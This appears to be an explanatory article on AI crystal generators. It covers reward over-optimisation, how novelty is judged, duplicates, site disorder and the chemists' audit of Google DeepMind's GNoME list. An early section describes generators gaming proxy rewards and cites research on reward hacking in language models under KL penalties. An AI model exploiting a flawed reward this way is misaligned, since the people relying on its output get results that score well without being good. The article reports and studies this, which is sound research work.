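One of MatInvent's tests shows how a predictor's quality affects the result. Chen and colleagues wanted insulators with both a wide band gap and a high dielectric constant, two properties that usually conflict. They trained the generator on rewards from two machine-learned predictors, ranked its output by the product of the two predictions, and checked 200 crystals with DFT. More than 95% had a band gap above the required 3 eV, but only about 20% had a dielectric constant above the required 30. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the weaker predictor for dielectric constant. Training and selection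 both favoured crystals whose dielectric constants that predictor overestimated. The search was still worthwhile, since 17 of the 200 crystals met all three targets.

When the property took little enough compute to calculate with DFT, the reward came directly from DFT. Targeting a band gap took 1,600 DFT calculations over 100 rounds, compared with 42,000 labelled examples for MatterGen's own method.

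### Limits on how far training can move a model

MatInvent and OMatG both penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the trained model with probability P(x), it is

KL = Σ P(x) log[ P(x)/Q(x) ]

It is zero if the two models behave identically. The hope is that a model close to its starting point will stay where the reward is accurate. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, explains why this gives only partial protection. With a penalty of weight β, the best possible model satisfies

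P(x₁)/P(x₂) = [Q(x₁)/Q(x₂)] · exp[ (R(x₁) − R(x₂))/β ]

where R is the proxy reward. If the original model was equally likely to produce two crystals, only the proxy decides between them. An error of 2β in favour of the worse of two otherwise equal crystals makes it about seven times as likely as the better one. MatInvent's version of the penalty is weaker for crystals with high rewards, so a crystal with a mistakenly high reward also faces less resistance.

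Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in 2022, using language models. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller proxies on 90,000 of its verdicts. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n answers. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

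best of n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gaussian selection bias cannot explain the fall, because in that model true quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. The lithium–oxygen crystals may be another example of this. Larger proxies delayed the decline. A KL penalty had the same effect on the large model's score as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

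Kwa and colleagues later proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose some very rare output has an enormous false score t. A model that produces it with probability k/t gains about k in average reward. As t grows, that probability shrinks and the KL divergence approaches zero, so the average reward can be made arbitrarily high while the model behaves almost exactly as before. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to be light-tailed.

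They note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Prakash and colleagues put such a bound on the stability term, and it ended the lithium–oxygen exploit. The oxygen–fluorine crystals and repacked elements came afterwards, because neither needed an extreme score.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found the same rise and fall under a KL penalty when the proxy was heavy-tailed. Replacing KL with a related measure, Rényi divergence, gave more reliable results because it penalises concentration on a few outliers more heavily. Errors can also do harm without producing extreme scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output that gets a mediocre proxy score, if that score is still above the model's current average.

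The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends limiting the optimisation and repairing the reward together, because less optimisation does not make an unreliable reward reliable. How much optimisation a proxy can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among Gaussian variables after seeing M noisy comparisons between them. If the true rewards have standard deviation σ and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

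σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and only more data can. The data help slowly. In experiments with language models and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. Nobody has measured the equivalent curve for crystal generators and learned potentials.

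## Deciding whether a predicted crystal is new

Repacked magnesium can pass a benchmark's novelty test, but chemists usually expect more than that of a new material. Papers on crystal prediction use the word "new" in at least four ways:

- The crystal is absent from the data that trained the model.
- It is absent from some larger database of known or computed crystals.
- Its composition is new, but its atoms sit in an arrangement known from other compounds. Chemists call such an arrangement a structure type. Table salt and magnesium oxide share one.
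- The arrangement itself is new, so the crystal has a new structure type.

New structure types are rare. According to *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI models have so far produced new compositions within known structural families.

The 43 crystal structures that Szymanski and colleagues published with the A-Lab paper show how much the definition of "new" matters. Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, searched the Materials Project and the ICSD for the closest match to each structure.

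| What "new" means | New crystals out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Absent from the Materials Project data that trained GNoME | 1 |
| Absent from the ICSD at the same composition | 41 |
| Not found among compounds that somebody had already made | 35 |
| No ICSD entry with nearly the same arrangement of atoms | 0 |

The A-Lab worked from Materials Project structures, so they were expected to appear there, and a computed entry does not mean that anyone had made the compound. The first row is therefore limited evidence against novelty. The count of 41 in the second row is on the high side, because at least three of those crystals have the same formula as their closest ICSD entry and differ from it in how the atoms share sites.

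### One crystal, many unit cells

A crystal can be described correctly by infinitely many repeating cells. Doubling a cell's length or starting it at a different point gives another description of the same crystal. Crystallographers therefore choose the smallest possible cell and standardise its shape, but a tiny movement of the atoms can change which cell is smallest.

Anosova, Kurlin and Senechal (2024), in *The importance of definitions in crystallography*, use a one-dimensional example to show that a tiny shift in atomic positions can greatly change a crystal's smallest repeating cell. Atoms at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on form a pattern that repeats every 1 unit. If every second atom moves by 0.01, so that the atoms sit at 0, 1.01, 2, 3.01 and so on, the pattern repeats every 2 units. Moving only one atom in every thousand would make the smallest cell a thousand times longer. In three dimensions,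 such a shift can also change the space group. Measured positions always contain small errors, so two reports of the same material can list quite different cells.

This affected the debate over A-Lab's results. Chemists who audited them searched the ICSD by unit cell for MnAgO₂ and found an entry from 2021, too late for GNoME's training data. Widdowson and Kurlin found a hypothetical version from 2015, which the search had missed because its cell was described differently. By their measure, its atomic arrangement is closer to the A-Lab crystal's than the 2021 entry's is.

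### The pymatgen structure matcher

Most groups compare crystals with StructureMatcher, a program in the open-source library pymatgen. According to *All that structure matches does not glitter* (Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues, 2025), the program reduces both crystals to their smallest cells, looks for a way to line up the cell edges, rewrites one crystal in the other's coordinates, and measures how far apart the corresponding atoms are. The crystals count as a match if they agree within three tolerances.

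| Tolerance | Default | Usual setting in structure-prediction tests | Martirossyan and colleagues' setting for finding duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in cell lengths, as a fraction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Difference in cell angles | 5° | 10° | 0.4° |
| Mismatch in atomic positions, divided by (V/N)^(1/3) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

V is the volume of the cell and N is the number of atoms in it. In a crystal with 15 Å³ per atom, (V/N)^(1/3) is about 2.5 Å. The default setting therefore allows a mismatch of about 0.7 Å, and the looser setting allows about 1.2 Å, which is more than half the length of a typical metal–oxygen bond. Martirossyan and colleagues show a generated crystal that is badly distorted but still counts as a match at the looser setting.

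Loose tolerances make a model look better at predicting known structures, because more of its attempts match, but worse in a novelty test, because more of its crystals count as known. No single setting is therefore cautious for both purposes.

Some of the matcher's errors do not depend on its tolerances. It treats mirror-image crystals as identical unless the user turns that option off. It can also miss a known compound with site disorder when the prediction is an ordered version, as happened with MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆. *LeMat-GenBench* saves time by comparing only crystals with the same composition, so a known crystal with one element replaced passes its novelty test.

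### Measuring distance without a unit cell

Widdowson and Kurlin describe a crystal by the distances between its atoms, so the description doesn't depend on the choice of cell. For each atom in the cell, they list the distances to its k nearest neighbours in the infinite crystal, from shortest to longest. Atoms with identical lists are merged into one row, weighted by the fraction of the cell's atoms they make up. The resulting table is the crystal's Pointwise Distance Distribution (PDD).

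In the one-dimensional example, every atom of the original chain has the row (1, 1, 2, 2) for k = 4. A doubled cell contains two atoms, but their rows are identical and merge, so the PDD stays the same. If every second atom moves by 0.01, every row becomes (0.99, 1.01, 2, 2). This shift doubles the length of the smallest cell but changes no entry in the PDD by more than 0.01.

Distances to far neighbours depend mostly on density. Widdowson and Kurlin therefore subtract the expected trend, (3V/4πN)^(1/3) × k^(1/3), from the distance to the kth neighbour, and call the adjusted table the PDA. They compare two tables with the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average change that turns one set of weighted rows into the other. The local novelty distance of a crystal S from a database D is the distance to its nearest entry Q:

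LND(S; D) = min EMD( PDA(S; 100), PDA(Q; 100) )

They prove that if S is a copy of a database crystal with each atom moved by at most a small amount ε, its novelty distance is at most 2ε. A noisy copy therefore always has a small novelty distance, whatever cell its file uses. Widdowson and Kurlin (2021), in *Pointwise Distance Distributions for detecting near-duplicates in large materials databases*, report that the method compared nearly 2 million crystals within two hours on a desktop computer.

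The distance is designed to ignore which element each atom is, so that swapping elements in a known structure doesn't make it look new. But this also means different compounds can look the same. The distance between the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ and a lithium tantalum oxide in the ICSD rounds to 0.000 Å, though any chemist would consider them different materials. A small distance is good evidence that a structure type is already known, but deciding whether the compound is known also requires comparing the compositions.

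### Can any tolerance define "the same"?

Kurlin objects to tolerances in principle. Suppose two crystals count as the same whenever they are within 0.1 Å of each other. If A is 0.08 Å from B, and C is 0.08 Å from B on the other side, then B counts as the same as both, but A and C are 0.16 Å apart and count as different. If A and C must also count as the same, then a long enough chain of small steps can make any two crystals count as the same. A smaller tolerance only makes the chain longer. Anosova and colleagues therefore reserve "the same" for crystals that a rotation and a shift can match exactly, and would report a distance for all others.

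The argument shows that a tolerance can't sort crystals into separate classes, but it can still be used to check whether a particular crystal is within 0.01 Å of a known one. Widdowson and Kurlin use that cutoff themselves to count near-duplicates. Chaining is a practical risk when a program merges matching pairs into groups, as Martirossyan and colleagues did, though their strict tolerances make long chains less likely.

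A search of the Cambridge Structural Database using the 0.01 Å cutoff found 8,343 near-duplicates, or 0.92% of the structures analysed. The database holds over 1.4 million measured organic and metal-organic crystals. Its curators, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, replied in February 2026 with *Duplicate Dilemma*. They argue that a record of published experiments should contain repeats, because different groups measure the same compound and researchers reanalyse old data with better methods. About 5% of the compounds in the database have more than one entry, and the curators link different models of the same data.

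The curators accept that some near-duplicates are a sign of problems. Kurlin's group had found five pairs of different compounds with identical coordinates, and investigations led to the correction or retraction of three structures. Kurlin's *Duplicate dilemma*, a response from April 2026, complains that thousands more entries still await investigation. The two sides disagree less about computed databases. Nobody needs to record the same prediction twice, so the curators' defence of repeated measurements doesn't apply to GNoME.

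### Duplicates in GNoME

In December 2025, the magazine Chemical & Engineering News reported calls to retract the GNoME paper. Its feature, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, gives the Liverpool group's count of exact duplicates in the published list as 1,224 pairs, 43 triplets and one set of four. *ultra fast duplicate detection*, a summary on Kurlin's website, gives 1,089 pairs. Widdowson told the magazine that he would expect near-duplicates after GNoME swapped elements in a known crystal, because the simulation should then have shifted the atoms slightly, but that exact duplicates were harder to explain.

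The duplicates are evidence of poor checking, but removing every extra copy would shorten the list by only about 1,300 entries, or 0.3%.

The group also estimates that more than 10% of GNoME's stable crystals, or over 38,000 entries, may be near-duplicates of existing ones. Kurlin says that these can be crystals with an atom or two replaced. Many would therefore be new compositions in known structure types, as expected from a method based on substitution. They undermine the claim of discovery if "new" means a new structure, but do so much less if it means a compound nobody had listed.

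Kurlin notes that *Nature*'s correction of the A-Lab paper removed almost every use of "novel" and "discovery". His April 2026 article mentions no such correction to the GNoME paper.

### Novelty as a benchmark score

Duplicates also affect the datasets that researchers use to train and test generators. Carbon-24, a small and popular dataset, contains 10,153 structures of pure carbon. For every pair of structures, Martirossyan and colleagues searched for the tolerance at which the two stopped matching. Many pairs still matched at tolerances close to zero, which suggests that they were the same crystal described with different unit cells. Removing the duplicates left 4,250 structures, about 42% of the original dataset. If researchers split the original dataset at random, a model could be tested on a crystal that it had already seen in training under a different description.

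Even the reference databases contain duplicates. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025), which merges several of these databases, found about 4,700 duplicates within the Materials Project and 50,580 entries that the Materials Project shares with Alexandria.

Novelty scores fall as the reference set grows. *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) notes that the more known structures a prediction is compared with, the closer the nearest one tends to be. When *LeMat-GenBench* compared MatterGen's crystals only with MP-20, the model's training set, 83.1% were novel. Against LeMat-Bulk's roughly 5 million structures, 70.5% were. For another generator, DiffCSP, the larger set cut the SUN rate from 4.1% to almost zero, because it also supplied more competing phases for the convex hull.

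The benchmark checks, in order, that a crystal is valid, unique, novel, and stable or metastable. It also scores collections of crystals that no generative model produced, which makes its results easier to interpret.

| Source of 2,500 crystals | Novel | SUN crystals | mSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 70.5% | 2 | 15.8% |
| DiffCSP | 66.2% | 1 | 9.3% |
| PLaID++ | 24.2% | 22 | 7.8% |
| Random enumeration | 94.5% | 3 | 14.1% |
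| Ion substitution | 1.4% | 1 | 1.2% |
| Materials Project entries marked as experimental | 3.7% | 4 | 2.3% |

All 12 generators tested had SUN rates below 1%. PLaID++, a language model trained with reinforcement learning for stability, had the highest rate, but three-quarters of its output failed the novelty test or an earlier test.

Random enumeration follows a method that Szymanski and Bartel used in 2025 to compare generators with simpler approaches. A program takes known structure types, fills them with random elements whose charges balance, and keeps the crystals that CHGNet predicts to be metastable. Random enumeration's mSUN rate is within two percentage points of MatterGen's. All its crystals have known structure types, yet 94.5% count as novel, so a high mSUN rate is not evidence that a generator has found new structure types. Its performance depends heavily on the CHGNet filter,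 so the comparison does not show that random guessing would do as well without it.

The last row checks the test itself, because its compounds are already known. Even so, 3.7% of them pass as novel and four count as SUN, twice as many as for MatterGen. This is probably because LeMat-Bulk left out about 13,000 Materials Project entries with incompatible calculation settings. When SUN counts are this low, a few gaps in the reference data can affect them more than the differences between models do.

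Relaxing the crystals before scoring also changes the scores. The benchmark normally scores crystals as submitted, which favours generators that include relaxation. When its developers relaxed every crystal with the potential UMA, DiffCSP's mSUN rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%, as calculated from UMA's energies.

### AI proposals among 167,500 known crystals

In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured where each crystal lies among 167,500 ICSD entries instead of labelling it new or known. They described each structure numerically, grouped similar structures into communities, and followed the communities through time.

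Experimenters mostly stay close to what they know. Of 16,582 newly reported formulas, 82.9% fell within an existing community. The share of entries that formed a new community dropped from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. The communities appear to correspond to real lines of research. One contains 378 cuprates, the family of high-temperature superconductors discovered in 1986, and none of its members was published before then.

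Nguyen and colleagues then built a map from entries up to 2010 and placed later crystals on it. Of the later ICSD entries, 60.6% fell inside an existing community. The share for MatterGen's crystals was about 13 percentage points lower. It was 36.4% for GNoME's crystals and 35.8% for theoretical entries in the Materials Project, so GNoME's crystals are no further from known structures than those of conventional computational searches. A crystal outside every community may still be realistic, since about four in ten of the real crystals from the ICSD also fell outside.

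Compositions separate the sources more clearly. None of the 5,000 GNoME crystals tested had a formula that appears in the ICSD after 1980, compared with 21.8% of the theoretical Materials Project entries. Only 3.6% of the GNoME crystals used a combination of elements found there, although 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms. These 5,000 were a curated public sample, and nobody has fully described how they were chosen. The whole GNoME list probably does include some matching formulas, because Merchant and colleagues matched thousands of ICSD entries to GNoME compositions.

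Kurlin's complaint that GNoME copies known structures and this study's finding that most of the sample lies outside known communities can both be true, because his estimate covers little more than a tenth of the list. The methods also measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues' communities are broad, with an average of 44 space groups in each of the ten largest, so a slightly distorted copy of a known crystal would normally stay in the same community.

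### GdNiSn₄ and the case for a new structure type

Zhang and colleagues found GdNiSn₄, a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin, by growing crystals in the laboratory, and argued that its structure type was new. Two ICSD entries have the same space group and the same pattern of atomic sites as GdNiSn₄, so a simple search would match them to it. But their atoms are arranged quite differently, and the two structures are 0.75 and 1.02 Å from GdNiSn₄ by Widdowson and Kurlin's measure.

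The entry nearest to GdNiSn₄ was the Materials Project's LuNiSn₄, 0.036 Å away. On distance alone, GdNiSn₄ would look like a known structure with one element replaced. But the LuNiSn₄ structure, published in 2000, had warning signs, including tin atoms an impossible 1.0 to 1.5 Å apart. Zhang and colleagues grew new crystals of LuNiSn₄ and found that it has GdNiSn₄'s structure. The earlier researchers had reported an averaged, more symmetrical version, which the Materials Project had also used for related compounds. DFT relaxation seems to have moved the atoms partway to their correct positions, which would explain why the database entry was so close.

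An automatic novelty test would have rejected a real discovery because the reference database contained a mistaken version of it. The distance search helped the researchers find the entries they needed to examine, but they had to grow and measure new crystals to settle the question.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether generators could find the structure, which consists of two known kinds of layer stacked in a particular way. MatterGen received only the formula, and none of its 10,000 attempts at each compound matched. DiffCSP++ also received the correct space group and pattern of sites. It produced no matches at the default tolerances, but at looser ones it produced 6 for GdNiSn₄ and 13 for LuNiSn₄. The team did not relax the generated crystals before comparing them, and more attempts might have succeeded. The test covers one unusual family with 48 atoms in its conventional cell, but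 it suggests these models rarely find a new structure type even when its parts are familiar.

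## What chemists found in the GNoME list

Cheetham and Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, audited the GNoME list in 2024 for predictions that were credible, novel and useful. A prediction was credible if somebody could make the proposed composition and structure, novel if it was more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and useful if there was some evidence that the compound could do something. Cheetham and Seshadri accepted that a discovery does not need a new structure type, since most newly made compounds have familiar ones.

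The chemists read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a browsable part of the Materials Project, and noted obvious problems. They also picked ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870 stable crystals and searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) for the closest relative of each. They then counted how often each space group occurred in the full list. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

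### A known relative for every random entry

Cheetham and Seshadri found a known structural relative for each of the ten random entries. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ is an example of how they worked. Hafnium and zirconium are one of the most similar pairs of elements, and niobium probably mixes with them in a compound this rich in metal. Treating all three as one metal M gives M₁₆Ir₈N₄, or M₄Ir₂N, which matches Zr₄Ir₂N in the ICSD. The cubic unit cell of Zr₄Ir₂N is four times as large as the predicted cell, but the predicted cell has angles of 59.7°, and at exactly 60° it would also describe a cubic crystal.

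Other entries involved different substitutions. Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈ has the structure of a known compound that contains lanthanum instead of actinium and rubidium instead of thallium. Only Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ had the same space group as its relative, which belongs to a well-known family of alloys that can form from many mixtures of metals. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found a new composition in that family.

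The 250 Explorer entries contained similar cases. Ac(ErB₈)₃ is easier to recognise as AcEr₃(B₆)₄, a version of the common compound LaB₆ in which actinium and erbium occupy the lanthanum positions in a repeating order. Its cell is about 4.1 Å wide, like that of LaB₆, and four times as long. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is nearly identical to a phosphate described in 1976, and chemists already know that arsenates and phosphates often share structures.

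A few entries had compositions that were not credible, such as the fluorine-rich TbSmF₃₀. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, gave another example, H₂O₁₁, whose formula adds up to one molecule of water and five of oxygen. But most of the problems Cheetham and Seshadri describe involve plausible compositions with an implausible arrangement of atoms.

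### How site disorder makes a mixed compound look new

The main cause of these implausible arrangements is site disorder, which a standard DFT calculation has to replace with an ordered arrangement.

The GNoME entry TbSmSeO₂ is a simple example. Its known relative, La₂SeO₂, has five atoms in its unit cell, two of them lanthanum. The lanthanum atoms are equivalent because they sit on opposite sides of a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius, 0.92 and 0.96 Å, so Cheetham and Seshadri expect them to share the lanthanum positions at random. The two positions would then be equivalent on average, so the crystal would keep the symmetry of La₂SeO₂.

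A five-atom cell has only two metal positions, so in the calculation terbium has to go on one and samarium on the other. This makes the two positions different and removes the centre of symmetry. The result looks like a new, less symmetrical compound, but a chemist who mixed and heated the ingredients would probably get a blend with the La₂SeO₂ structure.

A larger cell could represent the blend better but would take much more computation. There are 184,756 ways to place ten terbium and ten samarium atoms on 20 sites, before allowing for symmetry, and a proper treatment has to consider many of them.

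The blend is likely to form because heat favours states that atoms can reach in many different ways. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give the standard formula for this configurational entropy when the mixing is completely random. For each shared site it is

S = −k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where xᵢ is the fraction of these sites that element i occupies and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. With equal amounts of two elements, S = k ln 2. Multiplying by the temperature gives the amount by which mixing lowers the free energy, the quantity that determines which state is stable at that temperature. At 1,300 K, a common temperature for making such compounds, this is

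8.617 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,300 × 0.693 = 0.078 eV per shared site

Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are on shared sites, so the benefit of mixing is 0.4 × 0.078, or about 0.031 eV/atom. The ordered crystal is more stable at 1,300 K only if putting terbium and samarium on separate sites lowers its energy by more than that. This figure assumes random mixing, which gives the largest possible entropy. Atoms in real crystals often prefer certain neighbours even without long-range order, which reduces the benefit somewhat, but two elements this similar should have only weak preferences.

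For example, if ordering lowered the energy of TbSmSeO₂ by 0.001 eV/atom, the ordered crystal would be more stable than the blend only below about 42 K, which is too cold for atoms in a solid to change places.

The DFT energy may therefore be correct, and the ordered crystal may be the most stable arrangement at absolute zero, even though nobody could make it. GNoME labels a crystal stable if its computed energy is below that of its competitors by any margin, and those competitors do not include the disordered blend.

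### Low symmetry across the whole list

If GNoME often separates elements that would normally mix, its crystals should be less symmetrical than real ones. Cheetham and Seshadri's count of space groups fits this. The four most common groups in the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they contain 134,799 entries, or 35% of the total. (The audit's figure is about 34%, but its counts add up to slightly more.) Among the 24 most common space groups in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

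The two most common space groups in the ICSD, Pnma and P2₁/c, each contain about 8% of its structures. Their shares of the GNoME list are 1.6% and 0.7%.

GNoME's partial swaps, which were used in about 60% of the crystals, probably contributed to the difference. Replacing only one of two equivalent atoms usually lowers the symmetry. Cheetham and Seshadri also considered the explanation that many real compounds become less symmetrical as they cool, and DFT describes them at absolute zero. They saw no evidence of this in the entries they examined.

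Treating every ordered arrangement as a separate compound also inflates the count. The entry TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ contains twelve rare-earth atoms for every four of cobalt, so its formula reduces to Ln₃Co, where Ln stands for any rare earth. Such compounds are known for most rare earths and for yttrium. Cheetham and Seshadri count 15 such elements with very similar chemistry. There are 455 ways to choose three of them, and each trio can appear in several ratios. A search that requires ordered cells can therefore list hundreds of separate crystals that a chemist would see as mixtures within one known family.

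### How much of the list is disordered?

Disorder is common in real crystals. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues found it in 47% of about 220,000 ICSD structures (*Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, 2025). In nearly three-quarters of these, different elements shared a site. The others had only positional disorder, in which an element is spread over several possible positions or fills only some of its sites. Most ordered crystals in the database contain three elements, while disordered ones most often contain four.

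Jakob and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from a compound's composition whether its elements would share sites. It was right for 90% of the ICSD structures held back for testing. Labelling every compound as ordered would have been right 65% of the time, and a simple rule based on which pairs of elements usually mix was right 75% of the time.

The network classified 80–84% of GNoME's compositions as disordered, compared with 39–47% of the Materials Project compositions that had no ICSD entry. The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter threshold, at which the network wrongly classified just under 5% of the ordered test compounds as disordered. If that error rate also held for GNoME, at least 79% of the list would be disordered. This version of the list had 554,054 crystals because it included those up to 0.001 eV/atom above the hull.

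The error rate may well differ for GNoME, because its compositions are unlike most of those in the ICSD. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that at least three elements are metals in 23% of the four-element compounds in the ICSD, but in 81% of the four-element GNoME compounds that the paper's model predicts can be made. More metals give more opportunities for mixing, which supports a high estimate, but the network had fewer examples of such compounds to learn from. The GNoME search also left out compositions already in databases built from ordered crystals, which may have removed many of the compounds most likely to be ordered.

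*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found a far smaller number. For each ordered crystal, it searched the ICSD for a disordered "parent", a more symmetrical crystal of the same elements that would become the ordered one if its shared sites were split. It found parents for only 367 of 50,000 GNoME crystals, or 0.73%.

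| Study | What it counts | GNoME crystals examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetham and Seshadri | Crystals with a known structural relative, which may contain other elements | 10 | 100% |
| Jakob and colleagues | Compositions that a network trained on the ICSD classifies as disordered | 554,054 | 80–84% |
| Yamazaki and colleagues | Crystals with a known disordered parent made of the same elements | 50,000 | 0.73% |

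These results are compatible. La₂SeO₂ counts as a relative of TbSmSeO₂ in the audit, but the search for parents would need an ICSD entry in which terbium and samarium share sites. Such entries are rare because, as Nguyen and colleagues found, the ICSD contains few of GNoME's element combinations. Yamazaki and colleagues also focused on orderings that fit in the parent's original cell, so their method would probably miss AcEr₃(B₆)₄, which needs a cell four times as long. They call their figure a lower bound.

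Yamazaki and colleagues also show that a crystal can be ordered even if it has a disordered relative. Of the ordered structures in the ICSD, 6.1% have a disordered parent in the same database, and the researchers think most of these compounds really exist in both forms. Probably well over half of the crystals in GNoME are disordered, since the network's estimate would have to be badly wrong for the share to be lower, but nobody has measured it by experiment.

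### Tools that look for disorder

A classifier like Jakob and colleagues' could run before any compute-intensive calculation and flag compositions that need closer study. The University of Bayreuth, where one of the classifier's developers works, has promoted it for this purpose in large-scale searches.

Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, offer a check on the structure itself. They used AI agents to propose and test about two million simple rules for ionic crystals, and kept eight. Under one rule, the number of distinct kinds of site divided by the total number of sites should be no more than two-thirds. La₂SeO₂ passes because its five atoms occupy three kinds of site, a ratio of 0.6. The ordered TbSmSeO₂ fails because no two of its atoms are equivalent, which makes the ratio 1. About 8% of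 real crystals in the data used to set the threshold also fail, so breaking the rule is a reason to recheck a structure but doesn't prove it wrong.

Neither check calculates which state is more stable. As Peng and Zhong explain, researchers can estimate this by sampling many arrangements and weighting them by energy, and machine-learned potentials make the sampling much faster. But energy differences of a few thousandths of an eV/atom can change the result, and the best potentials have average errors several times larger. Some of that error cancels when researchers compare arrangements of the same atoms, but older potentials such as CHGNet still underestimated the energy needed to mix the elements in one set of oxides, and so predicted mixing at too low a temperature.

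Generators can also avoid the problem by modeling disorder from the start. *Dis-GEN* (2025) presents a model trained on the ICSD that generates crystals with partly occupied sites. In *EP-Flow*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and predict a disordered structure from its chemical formula. Their model generates the cell, the atomic positions, and a table giving the fraction of each site that each element occupies. An ordered crystal is the special case in which every site holds a single element.

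Building symmetry into an ordinary generator also reduces the share of its crystals that have a known disordered parent. Yamazaki and colleagues compared two models trained on the same large dataset. The share was 3.7% for MatterGen, which places atoms freely, and 1.0% for WyFormer, which works with symmetrical sets of sites.

### How much the audit can prove

Ten random entries are a very small sample. If a fraction p of the list had no known relative, the chance that all ten entries would have one is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. The result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 26% of the list, or about 100,000 entries, lacks a known relative. To lower that limit to 1%, or about 3,800 entries, the auditors would have needed roughly 300 random entries, all with relatives.

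The search for relatives also relied heavily on judgement. Cheetham and Seshadri set no limit in advance on which elements they could treat as interchangeable, and a chemist who searches hard enough can find a relative for many crystals. The search also had no comparison group. New structure types are rare, so ten newly made compounds would probably have had relatives too. A known relative is therefore weak evidence against a prediction unless there is also reason to think the predicted ordering will not form.

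For that second point, Cheetham and Seshadri relied on chemical experience and did not calculate or measure any ordering energies. The predictions of Jakob and colleagues' network matched their judgement on nine of the ten entries. The exception was the actinium compound, and the network's training data included very few compounds of actinium and its neighbours. The match is reassuring, but the network was trained on the same published crystals that inform chemists' judgement, so its predictions aren't a fully independent check.

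Cheetham and Seshadri did not choose the first 250 Explorer entries at random, so these entries are better for identifying kinds of problems than for estimating how common those problems are. By contrast, the space-group count covers the whole list and needs no judgement about relatives. The difference it shows between GNoME and the ICSD is far too large to be due to chance. Song and colleagues also attribute GNoME's excess of low-symmetry crystals to artificial ordering.

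### Radioactive compounds and the test of usefulness

Some entries would be hard to use even if chemists could make them. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, elements that are radioactive and available only in minute amounts. About 6,750 of these compounds contain actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium-227. A further 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up about 11% of the list.

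Radioactive compounds inflate the reported total but are easy to filter out by element. It is harder to judge whether the rest are useful. The GNoME paper suggested that some of its crystals might conduct lithium ions, which solid-state batteries need. Cheetham and Seshadri find these candidates encouraging but doubt that they would work well, because they contain ions such as iodide and telluride. These ions let lithium move easily but tend to break down at battery voltages. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltages better but hold lithium more tightly.

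Cheetham and Seshadri conclude that Merchant and colleagues reported a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. This conclusion depends partly on their definition, which counts a compound as a material only when it shows some function. If Leslie Schoop of Princeton University is right that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the compounds in the ICSD, most of those compounds would not count as materials either.

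### DeepMind's reply and the case for a list of candidates

Google DeepMind told 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." Silicon Republic reports that a spokesperson told The Register the same. The company described the list as "candidate materials" and said that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of them independently. It also said it had deliberately used known structures with different elements.

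The last point is a fair answer to the complaint that the structures are familiar, but not to the complaint about disorder, which is that the predicted arrangement would not form at all. The hundreds of compounds already made are too small and unrepresentative a sample to answer that complaint either. The phrase "candidate materials" is more modest than the title of DeepMind's public announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*.

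The two sides disagree less about the method than about the claims. Cheetham and Seshadri write that GNoME "delivers credible overall compositions", which gives them confidence in the underlying approach. They also expect the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, although they had not found any. They advise building in more chemistry, for example by treating the rare earths as nearly interchangeable, and comparing predictions with known compounds before publishing them.

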